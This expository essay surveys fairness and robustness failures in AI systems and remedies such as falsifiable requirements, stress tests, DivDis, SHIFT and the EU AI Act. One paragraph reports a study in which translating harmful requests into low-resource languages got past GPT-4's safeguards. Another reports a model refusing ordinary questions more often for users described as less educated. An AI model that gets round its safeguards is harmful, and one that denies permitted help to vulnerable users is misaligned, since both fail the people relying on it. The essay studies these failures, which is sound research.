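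Comparing dialects of English avoids the translation problem. For *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2025) had speakers of African American English rewrite more than 1,200 problems in mathematics, logic and programming without changing the correct answers. Almost all the models, including GPT-4o, did significantly worse on the rewritten versions. The models could solve many of the same problems in standard English, so missing knowledge does not explain the decline.

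In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) added typing errors, extra spaces, uncertain phrasing or dramatic language to patients' messages without changing any medical facts. They then asked four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, what the patient should do. The changes made the models about 7–9% more likely to advise patients to look after themselves at home. People who are anxious or have limited English are more likely to write such messages. Because only the style changed, this is good evidence that the models responded to something irrelevant, but the study did not trace where in training they had learned to do so.

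In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems. When GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were given the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who discussed the same problems with these models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group that used its usual sources. Some participants gave the model incomplete information, and others did not follow a correct suggestion. The main result shows a gap between test and use for people in general, not for a particular group.

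Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested GPT-4's safeguards in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* by translating 520 harmful requests into other languages. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. The rate was 79% when the researchers tried several languages with little training data and counted a request as successful if it worked in any of them. This is probably because developers had done most of GPT-4's safety training in English, while the model could also follow instructions in other languages. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these numbers do not describe today's models. But *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, a review of nearly 300 papers by Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), found that even widely spoken languages other than English received little attention.

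Safeguards can also fail by withholding ordinary help. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) placed a short description of the user before each question. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus declined to answer about 11% of questions when the description was of a less educated person from abroad with limited English, compared with 3.6% when there was no description. The questions were the same, so the description caused the difference, though few real users introduce themselves this way.

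### Driverless cars and the limits of a written domain

Makers of driverless cars specify the domain of their systems more explicitly than most developers do. They define an *operational design domain*, which is the set of conditions in which a driving system is designed to work. It can cover places, road types, speeds, weather and time of day, and it can require or exclude particular road features. For example, a domain might include city streets and freeways in dry weather but exclude snow. Outside its domain, the car should stop safely or not set off.

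A specified domain protects people only if the car can detect when it is leaving that domain. When workers close a freeway that the car may normally use, the car has to infer the closure from cones, signs or the behaviour of police. Cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, drove into closed construction areas at least 13 times in April and May 2026, six times in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. Waymo told federal regulators that its cars in Phoenix had not recognised signs closing the ramps, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. The company suspended freeway rides and recalled nearly 4,000 cars.

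The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that three more Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on November 5. Another car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles removed freeways from Waymo's permit on November 11, calling the operation an imminent hazard, and that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city. In effect, the regulator limited Waymo's domain to roads where this failure had not arisen.

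Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports these events alongside the company's own safety figures. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers, and it reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents. According to a summary by Safe Home Alabama (2026), a separate study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found 68% fewer crashes per mile in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would usually report to the police. The IIHS researchers caution in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that companies and human drivers report crashes under different rules, so a fair comparison takes considerable adjustment.

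A driving system can have a low average risk and still have a serious weakness in construction zones. If closures accounted for one mile in 10,000, a crash rate there of 100 times the average would raise the total by only about 1%. The incidents are evidence of brittleness in a setting that is hard to define in advance, but nothing in the accounts suggests that passengers or workers of one age or skin tone were at greater risk than others. Waymo said the software failed to recognise the closures or gave priority to avoiding other hazards, which leaves open whether the fault lay in the training data, the requirements or the rules for choosing between hazards.

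*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) tested software that finds pedestrians in photographs from American roads. The detectors were about 5 percentage points less accurate on average for pedestrians with darker skin than for those with lighter skin. Differences in the time of day, or in how often something partly hid the person, did not explain the gap. Lighter-skinned pedestrians were much more common in the data, and giving more weight to darker-skinned pedestrians during training reduced the gap, which suggests that undersampling was part of the cause.

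A larger study, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that age mattered more. It tested eight detectors on 8,311 images, and the detectors missed children 20.14 percentage points more often than adults. Children are smaller in the image and probably rarer in the training data, and the comparison does not separate these explanations. An early version of the study also reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people more often, by about 7.5 points, but the final version emphasizes age.

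These detectors were research models that used single camera images. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses and does not depend on skin tone the way a photograph does. We therefore can't use the detector results to estimate how often a Waymo car would miss a child. We can't use the company's overall crash rate either, unless Waymo also reports results for child pedestrians and how often its cars encountered them.

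## Testing, choosing and limiting models before and during use

The first remedy is for developers to set requirements, before any training, that a test could show the model fails to meet. For example, they would decide how many missed child pedestrians are too many. Without that limit, a separate figure for children would do little to show whether the model is good enough.

### Writing a requirement that can fail

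No result can contradict the claim "The melanoma software must work on every skin type" until someone defines "work." A falsifiable version might read: "At every clinic that uses the software, and in each group that makes up at least 5% of the clinic's patients, the share of melanomas missed is less than 5 percentage points above the share missed in everyone else." This version specifies the place, the people, the error and the largest acceptable gap, so one clinic's results could refute it.

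A statement like this addresses underspecified requirements. It can't repair a flaw in training, but developers can use it to identify which flaws to look for. As Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence*, nobody can observe fairness or robustness directly, so developers measure something observable instead, and every substitution depends on assumptions. They surveyed 74 widely cited papers that propose or try to improve such measures. Only 30 discussed the scope or limits of what they proposed.

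The wording of the requirement also determines whether a company has to show that any gap is small. A company can meet a requirement of "no statistically significant gap" by testing very few people, but a test with too few people fails if the upper end of the confidence interval for the gap must lie below 5 points.

### Three kinds of stress test

D'Amour and colleagues used three kinds of stress test, and each exposes a different mechanism.

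| Stress test | What developers do | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| By group | Score each group's cases separately | High error that the average hides | Groups that nobody named or recorded |
| On shifted data | Test on another hospital, camera or period | Accuracy or fairness that depends on the original setting | Shifts that nobody sampled |
| On paired inputs | Change one thing about an input and compare the two answers | Shortcuts | Errors that both versions share |

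Developers can combine the three, for example by reporting each group's results from a test at a new hospital.

Paired inputs give the most information per person. To test for the ink shortcut, a clinic could photograph each mole before and after a nurse draws on the surrounding skin. Because the mole is the same, any change in the model's answer comes from the ink or from small differences between the shots. If ink changes the answer for 3% of moles, 100 pairs have a 95% chance of including at least one change. The method works less well for attributes that can't be changed without altering something else. An image editor that darkens a patient's skin may also blur the mole, and the model may respond to the blur.

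A program that answers "benign" to every photograph would pass any test that only checks whether answers stay the same. Developers therefore also need an accuracy requirement and some pairs of photographs for which the answer should change.

Passing a stress test is also only limited evidence that a model works well. HateCheck, one of the test suites that Roth and colleagues examine, tests 29 abilities that a hate speech detector needs, such as distinguishing abuse from a post that quotes abuse to condemn it. Its creators warn that a good result shows only that the detector lacks the weaknesses it was tested for.

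### How many people a group test needs

Suppose a model errs on 10% of most people and 15% of one group. For a comparison of two groups of equal size, the standard approximation for the number of people needed in each is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. The value of $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The value of $z_\beta$ depends on the *power*, the probability that the test detects the gap if it exists, and is 0.84 for a power of 80%. This gives

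$$n=\frac{7.85\times(0.09+0.1275)}{0.05^2}\approx 683$$

| Test for a gap between 10% and 15% | People needed |
|---|---|
| 80% power, equal numbers | 683 per group |
| 90% power, equal numbers | 915 per group |
| 80% power, with a Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons | 1,159 per group |
| 80% power, random sample in which the group makes up 5% | about 8,300, including 415 from the group |

A test of 2,000 people with 100 from the group would detect this gap only about 28% of the time. A test with equal numbers from inside and outside the group needs 1,366 people in total, about a sixth as many as the random sample. Developers should therefore oversample small groups for testing, even when they see no reason to do so for training.

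Testing a requirement about missed diagnoses takes a much larger sample, because only people who have the disease can have it missed. If one in 20 photographed moles is a melanoma, finding 683 melanomas per group takes about 13,660 moles from each group.

Showing that a gap is small requires a separate calculation. If the true error rate is 10% in both groups, testing about 446 people per group gives an 80% chance that the one-sided upper 95% confidence limit for the gap falls below 5 percentage points. A company that can't recruit that many people can still report the uncertainty, but it can't claim to have met the requirement.

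### Why group scores can mislead

Scoring a model separately for each group, called *disaggregated evaluation*, produces results that need interpretation even when they are precise. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even a model that makes the best possible predictions for every group will usually score differently across groups, because the groups differ in how common a condition is or how hard their cases are to judge.

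Equal scores can be the wrong target, as in a hypothetical case where half of the older patients' moles are hard to judge, compared with a fifth of the younger patients'.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model C, error on easy moles | 2% | 2% |
| Model C, error on hard moles | 30% | 30% |
| **Model C, all moles** | **16%** | **7.6%** |
| Model D, error on easy moles | 2% | 12.5% |
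| Model D, error on hard moles | 30% | 30% |
| **Model D, all moles** | **16%** | **16%** |

A rule that demands equal error rates would select model D, which is worse for younger patients and no better for older ones.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a *controlled evaluation* to go with the ordinary scores. For group $a$, it compares the group's own average with that of the whole population, after reweighting the population to match the group on some variable $V$:

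$$T_a=\mathbb{E}[m\mid A=a]-M_a$$

Here $m$ is the score for one case, $A$ is the person's group, and $M_a$ is the reweighted average. In this example, $V$ is the difficulty of the mole, and the two age groups are equally large. For younger patients, model C gives $T=7.6\%-7.6\%=0$, so the whole gap comes from the difference in difficulty. Model D gives $T=16\%-12.8\%=3.2$ points, so it performs worse on younger patients' moles than on similar moles in the population as a whole.

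A gap may be avoidable even when the controlled evaluation returns zero. Perhaps model C misjudges 30% of hard moles only because its training data contained few of them, and better data would halve that rate. Older patients would gain most from the better data, yet the evaluation would still return zero. The evaluation can also miss a problem when groups have almost no similar cases in common, because matching on the inputs then attributes any difference between the groups to their inputs. Developers should use the calculation to investigate a gap and shouldn't cite it to excuse one.

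Pfohl and colleagues also applied the method to US census data. A model predicted income better for some racial and ethnic groups than for others, and differences in the recorded features explained much of that variation. They generally did not explain the variation in how well a model predicted public health insurance coverage. For insurance, knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the relationship between the recorded features and coverage differed between groups.

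Biased sampling creates a harder problem because it can make a test show a false gap between groups or reverse a real one. Suppose software detects 70% of early melanomas and 95% of advanced ones, and half of all melanomas are early in both richer and poorer patients. Its true detection rate is then 82.5% in each group. If poorer patients reach the clinic late, so that only 10% of their melanomas in the test data are early, the measured rate for them will be 92.5%. Now suppose the software detects only 50% of poorer patients' early melanomas. Its true rate for them is 72.5%, ten points below the rate for richer patients, but the measured rate is 90.5%, eight points above.

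According to Pfohl and colleagues, group scores and controlled evaluations may both be invalid for such data unless evaluators make explicit assumptions about how people entered the sample. In this example, a cancer registry that records stage at diagnosis might help, but only if it also includes patients who never came to the clinic.

### Choosing among models that tie

Even with sound tests, developers may have several models that score equally on data from the original clinics, and they need a way to pick the one that will work elsewhere. They can produce candidates by retraining with several random seeds, but if every run learns the same shortcut, no candidate will work better elsewhere than the others.

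*DivDis*, short for "diversify and disambiguate", deals with this by making the candidates differ. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) introduced it in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It needs labelled examples from the original source and unlabelled ones from the target setting, and it works in four steps:

1. Build one neural network with two or more final layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer.
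2. Train every head to predict the labels in the source data.
3. At the same time, penalise the heads if one head's answers on the target data help to predict another's.
4. Find the target examples on which the heads disagree most, ask an expert to label a few, and keep the head that gets the most right.

The training objective combines three terms:

$$\sum_i L(f_i)+\lambda_1\sum_{i\neq j} I(\hat y_i;\hat y_j)+\lambda_2\sum_i D\big(p(\hat y_i)\,\|\,p(y)\big)$$

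$L(f_i)$ is head $i$'s loss on the source data. $I$ is *mutual information*, which is zero when knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. Lee and colleagues use it because rewarding disagreement could produce two heads that rely on the same feature but always give opposite answers. $D$ measures how far a head's mix of answers is from an expected mix $p(y)$, and penalizing it discourages the head from giving the same answer to every input. Each $\lambda$ sets the strength of one penalty.

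Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds harder by removing every bird on a mismatched background from the labelled training data, so that background predicted the label as well as bird type did. DivDis, which chose between two heads, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8% when combined. Using extra labels to choose between them raised this only to 36.0%, because neither network performed well.

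A few labels can be enough to identify the better head because the expert sees only disputed examples. In a yes-or-no task with two heads, exactly one head is right on each of these. If the better head is right on 90% of them, five labels are enough to identify it 99% of the time, but if it is right on 60%, 15 labels identify it only 79% of the time.

The results varied by dataset. On Camelyon17, where the task is to recognise tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%. Another method, JTT, reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it with group labels, but only 40.6% without them. DivDis also needs target data that include the people at risk. If the new clinic's unlabelled photographs contain almost nobody with dark skin, training is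 unlikely to make the heads differ on dark skin, and the expert may never see a relevant case.

### Why the original test can't make the choice

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) argue in *Predicting is not Understanding* that, without further assumptions, developers can't identify the model that will work best elsewhere from scores on the original data source, because models that give the same answers on that source get the same score however much they differ elsewhere. To choose between such models, developers need labelled data collected elsewhere, an expert who knows which features should matter, or an assumption about what will stay the same.

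Teney and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images made of four tiles, each showing a different kind of object. In the training data, any one tile was enough to predict the label. In each of four tests, only one tile still predicted it. An ordinary network scored 99.8% when that tile was the easiest, a handwritten digit, but about 50% when it was any of the others. The researchers then trained eight models together and penalised them for responding to the same changes in an image. After further training, the best model for each test scored 84.8% on average, close to the 85.5% from training directly on data like each test. Because different models did well in different settings, choosing one still required knowing which setting to expect.

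On Camelyon17, models' accuracy at the training hospitals did not correlate with their accuracy at either of two sets of new hospitals. The model that did best at one set was typically not the one that did best at the other. Labelling 1% of the images from the final test hospital, fewer than 1,000, largely solved the problem, because accuracy on that small sample correlated at 0.9987 with accuracy on the full test.

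Earlier research suggested that a model's accuracy in the original setting is often a good guide to its accuracy elsewhere, and Teney and colleagues accept that this may be a useful rule of thumb. This held for the Boston X-ray models' average performance, but much less well for their fairness. A local sample of 1,000 may therefore be enough to choose a model by average accuracy, but if a group makes up 5% of the sample, the choice for that group depends on 50 people.

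### Limiting where the model may answer

If no available model meets the requirement for some people, developers can restrict its use. The simplest way is to state an *intended purpose*, such as "for photographs of adults taken with these three cameras". This addresses distribution shift by keeping the system inside its specified domain, but only if staff or software can recognise when a case falls outside it. British police officers and Waymo's cars sometimes failed to do this. People excluded by a restriction are also safe from the software's mistakes but get no benefit from it, as when developers exclude dark-skinned patients because they tested too few of them.

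A more flexible restriction is *abstention*, in which the software gives no answer when its confidence is low and refers the case to a person. Abstention works well if the errors are concentrated among low-confidence cases, but a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong with high confidence. The invented figures below show a model before and after its developers added abstention.

| | Majority | Smaller group | Everyone |
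|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Errors if it answers every case | 48 (4.8%) | 30 (30%) | 78 (7.1%) |
| Patients it answers with abstention | 900 | 60 | 960 |
| Errors among those answers | 18 (2.0%) | 24 (40%) | 42 (4.4%) |

Abstention makes the release look safer by reducing the average error rate from 7.1% to 4.4%, but it raises the smaller group's error rate from 30% to 40%. The software also declines to answer for 40% of that group, compared with 10% of the majority. Some patients in the smaller group benefit, because a person now sees six of the 30 cases that the model would have got wrong. The other 24 patients still get a wrong answer, which the software presents as confident.

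Developers could instead have the software abstain whenever two deliberately different models disagree. In Waterbirds, a model that recognises birds perfectly and one that recognises only backgrounds would agree on every image where bird and background match, and disagree on every image where they don't. Abstaining would remove the shortcut errors, but the software would refuse only images from the minority groups. Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens after a refusal. For a patient in a Thai clinic, a rejected photograph meant a trip to a specialist elsewhere. The requirement should therefore limit each group's refusal rate as well as its error rate.

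### Monitoring for groups whose results get worse

A model that passed every test can still get worse when patients, equipment or record-keeping change, and monitoring average accuracy may not reveal the decline. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents *SHIFT*, a method that finds groups for whom a model now performs much worse and suggests a cause.

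The users first set the smallest group that matters, $\epsilon$, and the largest acceptable rise in error, $\tau$. SHIFT then tests the claim that no group larger than $\epsilon$ has a rise above $\tau$, much like the falsifiable requirement for the melanoma software. For a group $G$, it splits the change in error between the old setting (0) and the new one (1) into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_1-Z_0\mid G]}_{\text{same kinds of people, new error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_1[Z_0\mid G]-\mathbb{E}_0[Z_0\mid G]}_{\text{different mix of people}}$$

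$Z_0$ and $Z_1$ are the expected errors for a person with given features in the old and new settings. SHIFT tests each part separately. Like *SubROC*, it uses one portion of the data to find the group most likely to exceed the limit, then checks that group in the rest. If SHIFT confirms a problem, it looks for a few variables that could explain the problem, and staff investigate those variables.

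One case study shows why the cause of a decline in accuracy matters. Singh and colleagues took a model that predicted unplanned returns to an academic hospital and applied it to patients at a safety-net hospital, which serves many people with little or no insurance. Accuracy fell by 6.1 percentage points on average, but by 15.4 points in a group that made up 41.8% of the new patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits, which the two hospitals had extracted from their records differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the part of the decline due to a different mix of inputs was no longer significant. Retraining the model might have hidden the mistake without fixing the records.

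In another case, a model trained to predict public health insurance in Nebraska was 13.7 points less accurate in Louisiana. SHIFT identified a group, about half of the Louisiana data, for which accuracy fell by 19.4 points. Updating the model only for that group, and only for demographic variables, raised overall AUROC from 0.692 to 0.748, while retraining it for everyone raised it to 0.730. The confidence intervals of the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

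SHIFT needs true outcomes from the new setting, which for a melanoma may take months to confirm. The groups it found in these two cases were also large. In simulations with 8,000 examples from each setting, it detected a harmful change in the mix of people 94% of the time, but a change in how features relate to outcomes only 56% of the time. Older methods detected these changes at most 46% and 26% of the time, respectively. Finding no problem in a group that makes up 5% of patients would therefore be weak reassurance unless the clinic has many patients.

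### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires several of these remedies for *high-risk* systems, including systems used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement.

- Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. The data must suit the groups on whom the organisation will use the system, and must reflect the place and conditions of use. Providers also have to look for biases and gaps in the data.
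- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life. Providers have to state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use.

These duties do not yet apply. In June, the European Parliament approved changes meant to simplify compliance while keeping the law's main provisions (*AI Act*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the deadline for eight listed areas of use by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems, such as those built into products that EU law already regulates, have until August 2028. The data duties for the eight areas did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic, though Raposo's complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems.

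According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a company that repurposes someone else's system for a new, high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. This rule addresses part of the portability trap. An organisation that uses an already high-risk system for its original purpose has to follow the instructions for use, so its patients or applicants depend on how precisely the provider described the conditions of use.

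The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum number of people to test. Whether data are "sufficiently representative" can be tested only once someone sets figures, which the Act leaves largely to standards bodies and providers. Roth and colleagues also point out that the duty to correct bias explicitly covers only the data, though courts could read it more broadly. Ganesh and colleagues' experiments with the order of training examples showed that representative data do not guarantee a fair model.

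### When a test becomes a target

Roth and colleagues raise a serious objection to adding more tests: improving a system on a stated measure can make it worse at its main task or on other measures. They call this *specification overfitting*. For example, a developer might train the melanoma software on pairs of images with and without purple ink until it passes the ink test, but the software might then ignore purple lesions.

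Legal standards could strengthen that incentive. Under the AI Act, a system that meets an official European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. Roth and colleagues argue that this arrangement assumes that some measure captures each requirement accurately, and that adjusting a system to satisfy the measure won't harm it in other ways.

Of the 74 papers surveyed, 62 tried to improve a measure of robustness, fairness or some specific ability. Sixteen of those 62 included no analysis that could reveal specification overfitting. Fifty-nine of the 74 gave no advice on how developers should use the measure. These counts show that researchers often fail to check for the problem, but they don't measure how often it occurs.

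The objection supports changing how developers use tests more than it supports having fewer of them, because without a stress test, chance or a shortcut may decide how the model treats a small group. Developers can partly address the objection by finding and fixing faults with one set of cases and leaving a different, unseen set to an independent tester. The second audit of face-analysis products lacked this safeguard. Testers can also report average accuracy, each group's accuracy and several stress tests together, so that a gain on one measure can't easily hide a loss on another. An unseen test loses its value if developers keep submitting new versions until one passes, so the tester needs fresh cases from time to time.

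### Who decides what to test

The other objection is that testing cannot determine what the requirement should be. In the melanoma example, someone chose to protect groups that make up at least 5% of patients. A group that makes up 4% gets no protection under that rule, and no experiment can show whether it should. Lowering the threshold for reporting a melanoma would save some lives but cause more needless surgery, and patients may reasonably disagree about how much needless surgery is acceptable for each life saved.

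In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that developers choose between options that are *on a par* when they decide whom a system serves, which features it uses, what it optimises and how people can challenge it. The term comes from the philosopher Ruth Chang and describes options that matter about equally but differ so much in kind that neither is better and they are not simply equal. Developers can't settle these choices mathematically, and they have no special authority to settle them for others. Dobbe and colleagues also warn that poor checks on how a system performs in practice are especially dangerous for undersampled groups, whose members are often missing from design teams too.

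They propose giving the people affected a continuing say. Developers should set up ways for people to object to the specification, and should treat an objection as evidence that the specification may need to change. People should be able to withdraw from the system or influence it from within. If disagreement persists, not building the system should remain an option.

One objection is that this could make agreement impossible, or let large groups outvote the small ones that bear the most risk. Dobbe and colleagues describe their framework as conceptual, and it gives no rule for when the discussion should end or whose objection should prevail. In medicine, refusing to build software that would have saved lives also harms people. These are reasons to design the process carefully, but they don't make the choice of a 5% limit a technical matter.

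Falsifiable requirements and public participation can support each other. People can object to a requirement such as "less than 5 points in every group above 5%" much more effectively than to "fair", and they can learn the drawbacks of each option from test results. The people in the British police database, by contrast, had no say when police chiefs tightened the match threshold and then reversed the change, and they had no way to withdraw.
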